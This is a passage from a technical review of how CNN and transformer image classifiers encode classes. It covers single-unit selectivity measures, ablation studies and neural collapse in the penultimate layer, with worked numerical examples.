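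Suppose a unit has activation 10 for a tenth of the images of class A and 0 for all other images. Its average activation is 1 for A and 0 for the other classes, so its selectivity index is $(1-0)/(1+0) = 1$, the highest possible value. Its precision is also perfect, because only images of A activate it. But its recall and informedness are both only 0.1, because it doesn't respond to 90% of the images of A.

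The index can also be far too low, or hide the fact that a unit serves many classes. The table compares the first unit with two others, assuming 1,000 classes of equal size and the best threshold for class A:

| Unit | Selectivity index | Precision | Recall | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for a tenth of A, 0 otherwise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 for all of A, 9 otherwise | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
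| 10 for all of A and of 49 other classes, 0 otherwise | 0.91 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The last unit responds equally to 50 classes and still has an index above 0.9, because the responses to 49 classes barely raise an average over 999. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit with a high index responds weakly or not at all to most classes, but it may still respond strongly to more than one.

### The Monarch butterfly units

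Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared these scores on AlexNet in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. Leaving out misclassified images should make class units easier to find, because it removes the images most likely to activate the wrong unit.

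No sampled unit was more active for every image in a class than for any image outside it. Gale and colleagues measured precision among the 60 images that activated each unit most, and only 14 fc7 units scored above 0.9. Class units seem much more common by the selectivity index, on which 1,487 of the sampled fc7 units (two thirds) scored above 0.9.

Units with a high index for one class often had a high index for others too. One fc7 unit had an index of 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was "orangutan", at only 14%. Across the fc7 units, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. The 50-class unit in the table would produce the same pattern.

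A stricter measure is recall at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image of any other class. The highest value in the sample was 0.08, for an fc7 unit that responds to Monarch butterflies, even though the unit had a selectivity index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97. A single odd photograph among hundreds of thousands can greatly lower a unit's score, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

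They describe another Monarch unit, number 1199 in fc6, in more detail. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are Monarchs, for a precision of 0.98. Its selectivity index is 0.92. A gallery of its top images would show almost nothing but Monarchs, but those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the sample. Activations for Monarchs range from 0 to 95 with a mean of 39, and 72 Monarch images do not activate the unit.

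A lower threshold catches more Monarchs but lets in other images. At the best threshold, the unit's informedness is 0.82, which is high. Gale and colleagues nevertheless report that over 99% of the images above this threshold are not Monarchs. This figure is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, which is much lower. Since 5.8% of Monarchs have an activation of 0, recall cannot exceed 0.942, so an informedness of 0.82 implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 12%. But the sample contains about 580 images of other classes for every Monarch, and 12% of them still outnumber the Monarchs by more than 70 to 1. (These numbers imply a share slightly under 99%, but the conclusion is the same.)

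The unit therefore carries a lot of information about Monarchs but is a poor Monarch detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. They acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. Under one modest standard they consider, most images of the class must activate the unit, and most images that activate it must belong to the class. Unit 1199 fails one of these conditions at each of the two thresholds they report.

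Gale and colleagues contrast these results with earlier work on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Some of those networks, trained to hold several words in short-term memory, developed units that fully separated one letter or word from the rest. This is possibly because overlapping patterns become ambiguous when a network must keep several items active at once, whereas an image classifier handles one image at a time. The recurrent networks were also much smaller, so Gale and colleagues leave the explanation open.

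### Labels from concepts and from people

A unit may also stand for something other than a class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared units with a large set of visual concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours, using images in which people had marked where each concept appears. They divided the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area where either is true. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept if this ratio was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since the two regions need to share only about 4% of their combined area.

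Gale and colleagues checked units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (also known as InceptionV1) that this method had labelled as bus detectors. The test set contained 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of them from three classes of bus. One VGG-16 unit had an average activation of 158 for buses and 15 for other images, but it was also active for 49% of the other images. Of the 100 images that activated it most, 53 were buses, and the highest count for any of the bus units was 58.

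Buses make up only 0.3% of the test set, so 53 in 100 is a strong preference. Some of the false alarms may be correct detections, because ImageNet gives each photograph one label, and a bus in a picture labelled "traffic light" is counted as an error. The results still don't support the claim that these units identify buses on their own.

Gale and colleagues also tested a popular way to label units by eye. For each unit, a program generated 100 pictures that activated it strongly, and volunteers judged whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of conv5 units and 3.1% of fc6 units, compared with 59.3% of output units, which have one class each by design. Even a clear label could mislead. The volunteers named "dogs" for one conv5 unit, and the image that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the unit's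 selectivity index was highest for the class "monitor".

### Switching off one unit at a time

Switching a unit off is called ablation. Morcos and colleagues set the activation of a unit (or a whole channel in convolutional layers) to zero for every image and measured how much the loss on test images rose. They did this in a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

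If a network relied mainly on class units, switching off its most selective units should do the most damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ResNet-50, switching off selective units did no more damage than switching off others.

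Morcos and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, so the flaws of the selectivity index do not fully explain it. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class, and it can be high for units that carry information about several classes.

They also found that networks that do well on new images depend less on individual units. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, then removed growing numbers of randomly chosen units. The five networks with the best test performance withstood this better than the five with the worst. Networks that had memorised random labels withstood it less well than networks trained on the true labels. Batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations, made networks better able to withstand the removal of units. It also lowered the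 units' selectivity index while raising their mutual information with the class.

From these results, Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm performance and that studying a network through them may be misleading, but the correlations alone do not show harm. Removing a unit does little damage if other units carry the same information, and the average drop in accuracy over all classes can be small even when one class is severely affected. With 1,000 equally common classes, misclassifying every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

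### Damage to single classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore measured the damage class by class. They used AlexNet and ResNet18, an 18-layer relative of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet or on Places, a dataset of 365 scene classes. They removed one unit at a time and recomputed the accuracy for every class on images held out from training.

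One conv5 unit in the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy by 50 points for "waterfall" and also reduced it for "fountain" and "hot spring". For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Accuracy rose slightly for a few classes that had no obvious connection to what the removed unit responds to.

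The worst of 365 class changes will usually be a loss, even if the changes are random. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of the layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a real unit. The unit axes therefore have a special role in these networks, even though the class scores alone would not require it.

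Zhou and colleagues also showed how their results fit with those of Morcos and colleagues. Switching off units with a high selectivity index reduced overall accuracy less than switching off less selective units, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. Both findings can hold because switching off a unit that matters for only a few classes can reduce accuracy only on those classes.

To see how many units a class depends on, they removed conv5 units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. On average, accuracy fell by about 28 points after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. Some classes fell to very low accuracy after 10 to 15 removals. Small groups of units in this layer are therefore necessary for recognising a class, but they may not be sufficient. Agrawal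 and colleagues tested sufficiency and found that most classes needed larger groups.

The units that Zhou and colleagues describe fit a distributed code better than a one-hot code. The bed unit responds to an object found in several kinds of room, and the waterfall unit matters for several scenes with water. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class a unit's removal would hurt most, using the unit's selectivity index for every class. The prediction was correct for 38% of units, far better than chance with 365 classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some units were important for most classes, some for specific classes and some for none.

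Training methods affect how concentrated the class information is. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with half of the conv5 channels switched off at random in each training batch, removing any one channel afterwards did much less damage to single classes. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Removing single units from the layer before, conv4, did more damage than before, as if part of the specialisation had moved there.

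### Raising and lowering selectivity during training

Ablation tests a finished network that has learned to use all its units, so it cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, changed selectivity during training instead. They added a term to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

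Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the selectivity index averaged over the units of each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. Training pushes selectivity down when $\alpha$ is negative and up when it is positive. They trained 20 networks from different random starts for each setting.

Three designs took part: ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures, and ResNet20 and a VGG16-like network on CIFAR-10. Lowering selectivity had these effects:

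| Network | Mean selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | Reduced about 2.5 times | No change |
| ResNet20 | Reduced about 20 times | About 2% lower |
| VGG16-like | Reduced 5 times | 0.5% lower |
| VGG16-like | Reduced 10 times | About 1% lower |

Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. For ResNet18, the loss was significant even at the smallest increase Leavitt and Morcos tried, and accuracy fell to about 25% at a strong setting. At a setting where accuracy had already fallen, most units were still active for at least 80% of images, so they had not reached a high index by firing for very few images, as the unit that fires for a tenth of class A does.

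A low index does not prove that the class information is gone. A network could lower the index by adding a constant to a unit's activations. If the averages are 10 for the preferred class and 1 for the rest, the index is 0.82. Adding 20 to both lowers it to 0.18, although the averages still differ by 9. A network could also spread the information over several units, so that a combination of them is selective even though no single unit is.

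Leavitt and Morcos made two checks that address much of this concern. They compared the activations of ordinary and low-selectivity networks using a method unaffected by rotations, stretches and shifts of the space, and the two still differed. They also searched for the combinations of units with the highest possible selectivity index, after shifting each combination's values so that the lowest was zero. This maximum was also lower in the low-selectivity networks, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Selective directions therefore still existed near the output, even when individual units had low indices.

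These experiments are better evidence than ablation that a classifier does not need selective units, because the networks learned to do without them. They don't show that selectivity is harmful in general. The accuracy gain appeared in only one of the three networks, and raising the index may interfere with training in ways that have little to do with how a classifier uses its selective units. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2018 study by Amjad and others in which removing units in groups suggested that selectivity is useful, although removing them one at a time did not.

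### Selective units early in training

It is unclear why classifiers develop so many selective units if they can manage without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked the selectivity index of ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. The index rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next three to five epochs, it fell quickly in stages 2 to 4 of the network and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in stage 5.

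They also removed units in order of selectivity, starting with the most selective, at different points in training, and compared this with removing units in random order. In stages 2 and 4, removing the selective units first did more damage in the early epochs than later on. The trend was less clear in stage 3. But even in the early epochs, removing units at random did more damage than removing the selective ones first. In stage 5, by contrast, removing the selective units first did more damage than random removal throughout training.

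The stage 5 result differs from that of Morcos and colleagues, who found no link between selectivity and damage in later layers. The difference may come from removing units cumulatively instead of one at a time. If several units support the same class, the damage may appear only when most of them are gone.

Ranadive and colleagues then used the method of Leavitt and Morcos to suppress selectivity during different periods of training. The final network was significantly worse when they suppressed it from the start, but suppressing it only from epoch 5 onwards made no substantial difference. They conclude that selective units in the early and intermediate layers help early in training, and that those in a finished network are largely left over from that phase.

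This is hard to reconcile with the ResNet18 result, in which suppression throughout training improved accuracy. Ranadive and colleagues used a deeper network and the full ImageNet, with 1,000 classes instead of 200, so the need for early selectivity may depend on the size of the task. In both studies, trained networks could reach their usual accuracy with much less selectivity than normal.

The reason the early phase matters is less certain. Ranadive and colleagues found that early and late layers arrange images in similar ways during the first epochs and become less similar afterwards. They suggest that the network is almost linear at first, so late layers can reuse crude class features from early ones. The timing fits this explanation but does not establish causation.

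### Vision transformers

It is less obvious what to record in a Vision Transformer, and *IRIS (2026)* compares three ways of defining a unit. Its main choice is a learned feature, a direction in activation space found by a separate algorithm, with its activity averaged over the image patches. A class can have its own direction without having its own unit, so looking for a class feature is different from looking for a class unit. *IRIS* tests whether features prefer edges of a particular orientation and does not address classes.

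*Sparse but Not Simpler (2026)* does score individual units by class. In the last block of a Vision Transformer, it examines the units inside the block's small fully connected network, known as the MLP. For each class $c$, it selects the 50 units with the largest value of

$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}\,(h_u-\bar h_u)\right|$$

where $z_c$ is the score of the class, $h_u$ the activation of unit $u$ and $\bar h_u$ its mean. This estimates how much the class score would change if the unit were set to its mean, without running a separate ablation for every unit.

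The method then uses the AUROC to measure how well each selected unit separates the class from other images. The AUROC is the probability that a random image of the class activates the unit more than a random image of another class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Like informedness, it does not depend on how rare a class is. The Monarch unit in fc6 would score at least 0.82, even though nearly all the images above its best threshold show something else. *Sparse but Not Simpler* therefore also measures how a unit's activity is divided among the classes, which would reveal a unit that is active for many of them. Because the paper scores only the 50 most influential units per class, high scores would not show that class units are common in the layer.

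Results may differ between parts of a transformer. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its units separately, as a convolutional layer does. The token vectors that pass from block to block do not go through such a function directly, so there is less reason to expect a class to line up with one of their coordinates. The recordings and ablations in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet do not test either part of a transformer or newer convolutional designs such as ConvNeXt, so their results may not hold in current image classifiers.

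## Class means and spread in the penultimate layer

Class means and covariances describe all the units of a layer together, unlike tests of single units. Late in training, the class means and spreads in the penultimate layer often approach a simple, symmetric pattern, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse in 2020.

### Training past zero error

A network that classifies all its training images correctly still has a loss above zero, because it gives the correct class a probability slightly below one. Further training can therefore reduce the loss. Papyan and colleagues call this further training the terminal phase. They date its start from the epoch in which training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), because wrong labels in some datasets can keep a network from reaching 100%.

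They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks. In DenseNet, layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The seven datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST, SVHN (house numbers), STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet and 350 on the others. Each class in a dataset had the same number of images. ImageNet had 600 per class, about half of the full dataset. They did not use data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters the training images.

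Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models in total, trying 10 learning rates for each ImageNet network and 25 for each of the others. For every combination of dataset and network family, they kept the model with the best test accuracy in the last epoch, so the published measurements describe 21 networks.

### The four properties

Let $C$ be the number of classes and $M$ the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, $\mu_c-\mu_G$. As before, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and offsets of the final linear step. Neural collapse consists of four tendencies as training continues.

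The first, NC1, is that images of a class converge on their class mean:

$$\Sigma_W \to 0$$

NC2 concerns the arrangement of the means. The centred class means approach equal lengths, and the angles between them approach the largest value that all pairs can share:

$$\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert-\lVert\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\rVert\to 0, \qquad \cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G)\to-\frac{1}{C-1}\quad (c\neq c')$$

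This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF. NC3 is that the weights for each class line up with the centred mean of that class, apart from a common scale:

$$\left\lVert\frac{W^\top}{\lVert W\rVert_F}-\frac{M}{\lVert M\rVert_F}\right\rVert_F\to 0$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Finally, NC4 is that the network's decisions approach those of the nearest-class-mean rule:

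$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c^\top h+b_c)\;\to\;\arg\min_c\,\lVert h-\mu_c\rVert$$

Papyan and colleagues tracked these tendencies with six quantities, each of which would be zero under complete collapse:

| Property | Quantity | Images |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})/C$ | Training |
| NC2, equal lengths | Standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average | Training |
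| NC2, equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes | Training |
| NC2, largest angles | Average distance of the cosines from $-1/(C-1)$ | Training |
| NC3 | Squared distance between the two scaled matrices | Training |
| NC4 | Share of images on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree | Test, with class means from training images |

All six fell as training progressed, and the changes continued after the training error had reached zero.

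Papyan and colleagues prove that NC1 and NC2 together imply NC3 and NC4. The proof is short for a network trained with squared error. If the activations are fixed and $\Sigma_T$ is their total covariance, the best weights are $W=\frac{1}{C}M^\top\Sigma_T^{+}$, where $^+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. When the classes have collapsed to points, all the remaining covariance is between classes, so $\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B=\frac{1}{C}MM^\top$ and the weights become $M^{+}$. For a simplex ETF, $M^{+}$ is a multiple of $M^\top$, which is NC3. Since the centred means also have equal lengths, the class with the nearest mean always gets the largest score, which is NC4. Papyan and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy.

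### The variability measure in numbers

Suppose a layer has a single unit. It has values 1 and 3 for the two images of one class and 7 and 9 for the two images of another. The class means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. Every image lies 1 from its class mean, so $\Sigma_W=1$. Both class means lie 3 from the overall mean, so $\Sigma_B=9$. The measure is

$$\frac{1}{C}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{9}\approx 0.056$$

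If the values moved to 1.9 and 2.1 for the first class and 7.9 and 8.1 for the second, $\Sigma_W$ would fall to 0.01 and the measure to about 0.00056.

With many units, $\Sigma_B$ usually has no ordinary inverse. The centred class means add up to zero, so they vary along at most $C-1$ directions, which is 9 for ten classes, however many units the layer has. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along these directions and is zero along all others. If $v_j$ are the directions and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the class means along each, then

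$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{+})=\sum_j\frac{v_j^\top\Sigma_W v_j}{\lambda_j}$$

Each term is the within-class variance along one direction divided by the between-class variance along the same direction. Dividing the sum by $C$ gives roughly the average of these ratios. A value above 1 means that images scatter around their class mean more than the class means scatter around the overall mean, on average over these directions.

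The measure leaves out any spread along directions in which the class means do not differ. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, all the within-class variance lies along the first axis, while the class means differ only along the second. The measure is therefore exactly zero even though the classes are long lines, so a low value does not by itself show that $\Sigma_W$ is close to zero. A simpler ratio, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W)/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_B)$, includes all directions and equals about 3,300 in this example.

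### The simplex ETF

For three classes, the centred means of a simplex ETF are the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin. Any two of them point 120 degrees apart, so the cosine between them is $-1/2$.

The general value follows from the fact that the centred means add up to zero. Scale them to length 1 and let $\rho$ be the cosine that every pair shares. The squared length of their sum contains $C$ terms equal to 1 and $C(C-1)$ terms equal to $\rho$, so

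$$0=C+C(C-1)\rho, \qquad \rho=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

No arrangement with equal angles can spread the vectors further apart, because a smaller $\rho$ would make the squared length negative.

With 1,000 classes, the cosine between centred means in an ETF is about $-0.001$ and the angle about 90.06 degrees, so the means are nearly perpendicular. This makes NC2 harder to confirm on ImageNet, because two random directions in a layer of 2,048 units are also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically within about 0.02 of zero. Nearly right angles are therefore weak evidence that training has arranged the means as an ETF, unless the cosines differ from $-0.001$ by much less than 0.02.

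### A one-hot code in rotated axes

Papyan and colleagues define the standard simplex ETF as the columns of

$$M^\star=\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The columns of $I$ are the one-hot vectors. Subtracting $\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ removes their average from each of them, and the square root rescales the results to length 1. With three classes, (1,0,0) first becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and then about (0.82, −0.41, −0.41).

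Any other simplex ETF has the form $\alpha U M^\star$. The number $\alpha$ sets the size, and $U$ places the vectors in a layer of $p$ units, in any orientation, without changing their angles or relative lengths. The definition requires $p$ to be at least $C$.

We can also run these steps backwards. If we centre the activations of a fully collapsed layer and rotate the axes so that the columns of $U$ become the first $C$ axes, the new unit $c$ has one value for every image of class $c$ and a single lower value for all other images. Shifting the lower value to zero and rescaling then gives a one-hot code.

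The same works for the earlier three-unit code that had no class units, in which classes A, B and C had the activations (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (0,1,1). Rotating the space by 180 degrees around the line through (0,0,0) and (1,1,1) turns these vectors into (1/3, 1/3, 4/3), (1/3, 4/3, 1/3) and (4/3, 1/3, 1/3). Subtracting 1/3 from each unit leaves (0,0,1), (0,1,0) and (1,0,0). A distributed code and a one-hot code can be the same arrangement of points described with different axes.

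Adding class D at (0,0,0) shows why $p$ must be at least $C$. The four points are equally far apart in three dimensions, and their centred vectors have pairwise cosines of $-1/3$, as in a simplex ETF for four classes. However, three axes cannot provide four class units under any rotation.

Collapsed classes are therefore clusters that behave like one-hot units in a rotated set of axes, so whether to call them "clusters" or "one-hot" depends partly on the axes. Zhou and colleagues found that the network's own axes are still special when they compared removing real units with removing random directions. Neural collapse cannot explain why the network's own axes differ from random ones, because its measures stay the same when the activations and final weights are rotated together. Even in a perfectly collapsed layer, each unit could respond to one class or to many, and only recordings of the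 units can show which.

### Training images and test images

Five of the six quantities are computed on training images. The sixth, NC4, measures whether two decision rules agree on test images, and they can agree on every image even if the classes are widely scattered. So none of the six quantities measures whether new images of the same class have similar activations.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of collapse. Under train collapse, the activations of every training image converge to the mean of its class as training continues. Strong test collapse requires the activations of every new image to converge to the point for its correct class, or for its most probable class if the image is ambiguous. Weak test collapse only requires them to converge to one of the $C$ class points,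 which may be the wrong one.

Their definitions require collapse for training sets of any size, which makes the strong form unrealistic. A network trained on ten images would have to place every new image at the correct point, and so would be an ideal classifier. The weak form is possible in principle, because one could add steps to a trained network that replace its activations with a one-hot vector for the predicted class. All new images would then land on $C$ points, whether or not the predictions were right.

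Hui and colleagues measured the spread by dividing the average squared distance of images from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. For weak collapse, they replaced the class means with centres found by k-means. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 for 80,000 steps, without augmentation, until the training error was zero and the loss was close to zero.

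The test images did not collapse in any of these settings. In a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the spread of the training images approached zero, while the strong and weak measures for the test images levelled off well above zero, with the weak measure lower. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, even the training images kept a noticeable spread.

Misclassified images account for part of the strong measure. Suppose a network with ten classes is right on 90% of test images, and every test image lands exactly on one of ten points arranged as a simplex ETF. If the errors are evenly distributed, each test class mean is about 0.89 times as far from the centre as the point for that class. The between-class variance is then 0.79 of what it would be without errors, and the within-class variance is 0.21 of that same value, a ratio of about 0.27. The strong measure therefore cannot approach zero without nearly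 perfect accuracy. The weak measure can, so the fact that it does not vanish is better evidence that new images scatter around the points.

More training data can also reduce the spread for test images while increasing it for training images. Hui and colleagues found this at the end of training for a ResNet18 trained on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and for a VGG network trained on FashionMNIST. The larger training spread may only mean that collapse takes longer with more data, and they expect the training spread to vanish eventually for every training set size.

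Papyan and colleagues suggested that collapse helps networks generalise, because test accuracy rose during the terminal phase. It rose in 18 of their 21 networks, and the median change across all 21 was 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, it rose only for VGG, from 47.3% to 50.1%, and fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for DenseNet. They also chose the models by test accuracy in the last epoch, which favours models that improve late. The results show that long training often does little harm and sometimes helps, but they don't isolate the effect of collapse.

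Hui and colleagues argue that train collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for good test performance. A network trained for less than one pass through a very large dataset never fits its training images closely, yet it can perform as well as one that does. A network could also map all the training images in each class to a single point but place new images at random. In two small experiments, they found that networks with more collapsed training activations adapted less well to finer class labels, which is consistent with collapse removing differences between subclasses.

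### ImageNet and ordinary training recipes

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that the original measurements already showed incomplete collapse on hard tasks. In the plots by Papyan and colleagues, the variability measure ends at around 0.0001 for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. It fell during training on ImageNet, so the classes moved towards collapse but ended far from single points.

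Zhu and colleagues also compare MNIST with ImageNet using a different ratio. For each class, they divide the typical distance of images from the class mean by the length of the mean, then average over the classes. The ratio was about 0.00075 for a ResNet-18 that they trained on MNIST. For ImageNet, they cite a value of about 0.33, more than 400 times as large, from *Classes Are Not Equal* by Cui and others (2024).

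This ratio divides by the length of the uncentred mean, so it can make classes look more compact than they are. In the one-unit example with values {1,3} and {7,9}, it is 1/2 for the first class and 1/8 for the second, averaging 0.31. Adding 100 to every activation lowers the average to about 0.01, although the classes are no better separated and the variability measure stays at 0.056. The value of 0.33 may therefore understate the overlap on ImageNet, where activations that cannot be negative may give all the class means a large shared component.

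The remaining spread also differs between classes. Zhu and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classifies every image in its best class but 16% of the images in its worst. Classes with low accuracy had more widely scattered activations, and this difference grew steadily during ordinary training. The weights of the final step had roughly equal lengths but unequal angles between them, and classes with high accuracy were further from the others. An ETF is symmetric across classes, so both differences are evidence against a complete collapse on ImageNet.

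Zhu and colleagues give two explanations. Collapse is harder to reach on a task with many classes and varied images, and common training methods hinder it. Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, long before collapse could be complete, and data augmentation adds variation within each class. The difficulty of the task must account for at least part of the result, because Papyan and colleagues used neither early stopping nor augmentation and still found a large spread on ImageNet.

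Long training with augmentation does not guarantee collapse, even on smaller datasets. In *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025) trained ordinary ResNets with random crops and flips for 800 epochs, mostly in the terminal phase. For each image, they divided the distance to the nearest mean of another class by the distance to its own class mean. They averaged this ratio over "all samples", so it is unclear how much test images contribute to the remaining spread.

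They compared these networks with others that had an extra linear layer before the final step. In those, the loss also penalized the squared length of this layer's activations, and they increased the penalty during training until it was very strong. The penalty pulls the activations for all images towards the origin, while the cross-entropy loss keeps the classes apart.

| Data | Network | Average distance ratio | Test accuracy |
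|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary ResNet-18 | 1.91 | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | With penalty, 64 units | 299 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 1.21 | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | With penalty, 128 units | 195 | 78.0% |

In the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, the nearest wrong class mean was on average only 21% further away than the correct one. With the penalty, each class shrank almost to a point. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point in both cases, but robustness improved much more. On CIFAR-10, the smallest change to an image that altered the prediction grew from about 1% to 59% of the length of the input vector.

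The penalised layers also show what full collapse looks like in individual units. Each unit took roughly one of two opposite values, and several classes shared each value. This code is distributed, but the axes still matter because every unit divides the classes into two groups. One version for CIFAR-100 had only 32 units and still reached a distance ratio of 214. Thirty-two units are too few for a one-hot code for 100 classes or for the corresponding simplex ETF, which needs 99 dimensions. Classes can therefore collapse to separate points without forming either pattern.

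### Collapse and the training loss

Collapse can occur long after the network fits the training images. Sakamoto and Sato (*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, 2025) studied this delay in connection with grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and improves on new data only much later. They divided the within-class variance by the squared length of the longest activation vector, so that scaling all activations by the same factor would not change the measure.

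For a simplified network trained with squared error, they derived times by which the loss and the spread are certain to be small. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and target levels $\epsilon_1$ for the loss and $\epsilon_2$ for the further decline of the spread, these times grow as

$$\tau_1\sim\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_1}, \qquad \tau_2\sim\frac{1}{\lambda\eta}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon_2}$$

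Making weight decay ten times weaker leaves $\tau_1$ unchanged and makes $\tau_2$ ten times longer. The theorem shows only that these times are sufficient, so collapse could happen earlier. The theorem also depends on special assumptions about the shape of the network and its initial weights.

The experiments support this. Sakamoto and Sato trained a four-layer fully connected network on MNIST, starting from weights eight times larger than usual to produce grokking. The network soon separated its training images by class, while many test images were still scattered across the boundaries between classes. The within-class spread of the training images fell later, at about the time test accuracy rose. Both changes came sooner with stronger weight decay. In the setting they examined most closely, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88% after 100,000 steps. The unusually large starting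 weights probably make the delay longer than in ordinary training.

Sakamoto and Sato also prove a limit on how far the spread of test images can exceed that of training images. Apart from factors that depend on the network, the limit shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n_c}$, where $n_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$. This is compatible with the results of Hui and colleagues. Collapse on the training images can reduce the spread of test images without eliminating it, and larger training sets should bring the spreads of training and test images closer together.

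In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) also need more than a low training loss to prove collapse. They analyse a three-layer network whose first two layers are extremely wide, and prove that its activations approximately satisfy NC1 when both the training loss and its gradient are small. The gradient measures how strongly the loss changes as the weights change, so a small gradient means that training has nearly stopped changing the weights. A network can reach a low loss well before that. For data with well-separated classes, they also prove that collapse and a vanishing test loss occur together, but this result does not cover datasets in which the classes overlap.

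*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that, across several architectures and datasets, collapse began just after the average length of the penultimate activation vectors reached a certain threshold. The threshold depended on the combination of model and dataset but hardly on the training settings. Depth, width and weight decay changed how soon a network reached it. Tracking the length during training takes little compute, but one would first have to measure the threshold for each combination of model and dataset. The regular timing does not establish that the length causes the collapse, since both could result from the same changes in the weights.

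## Whether clusters follow the labels or the images

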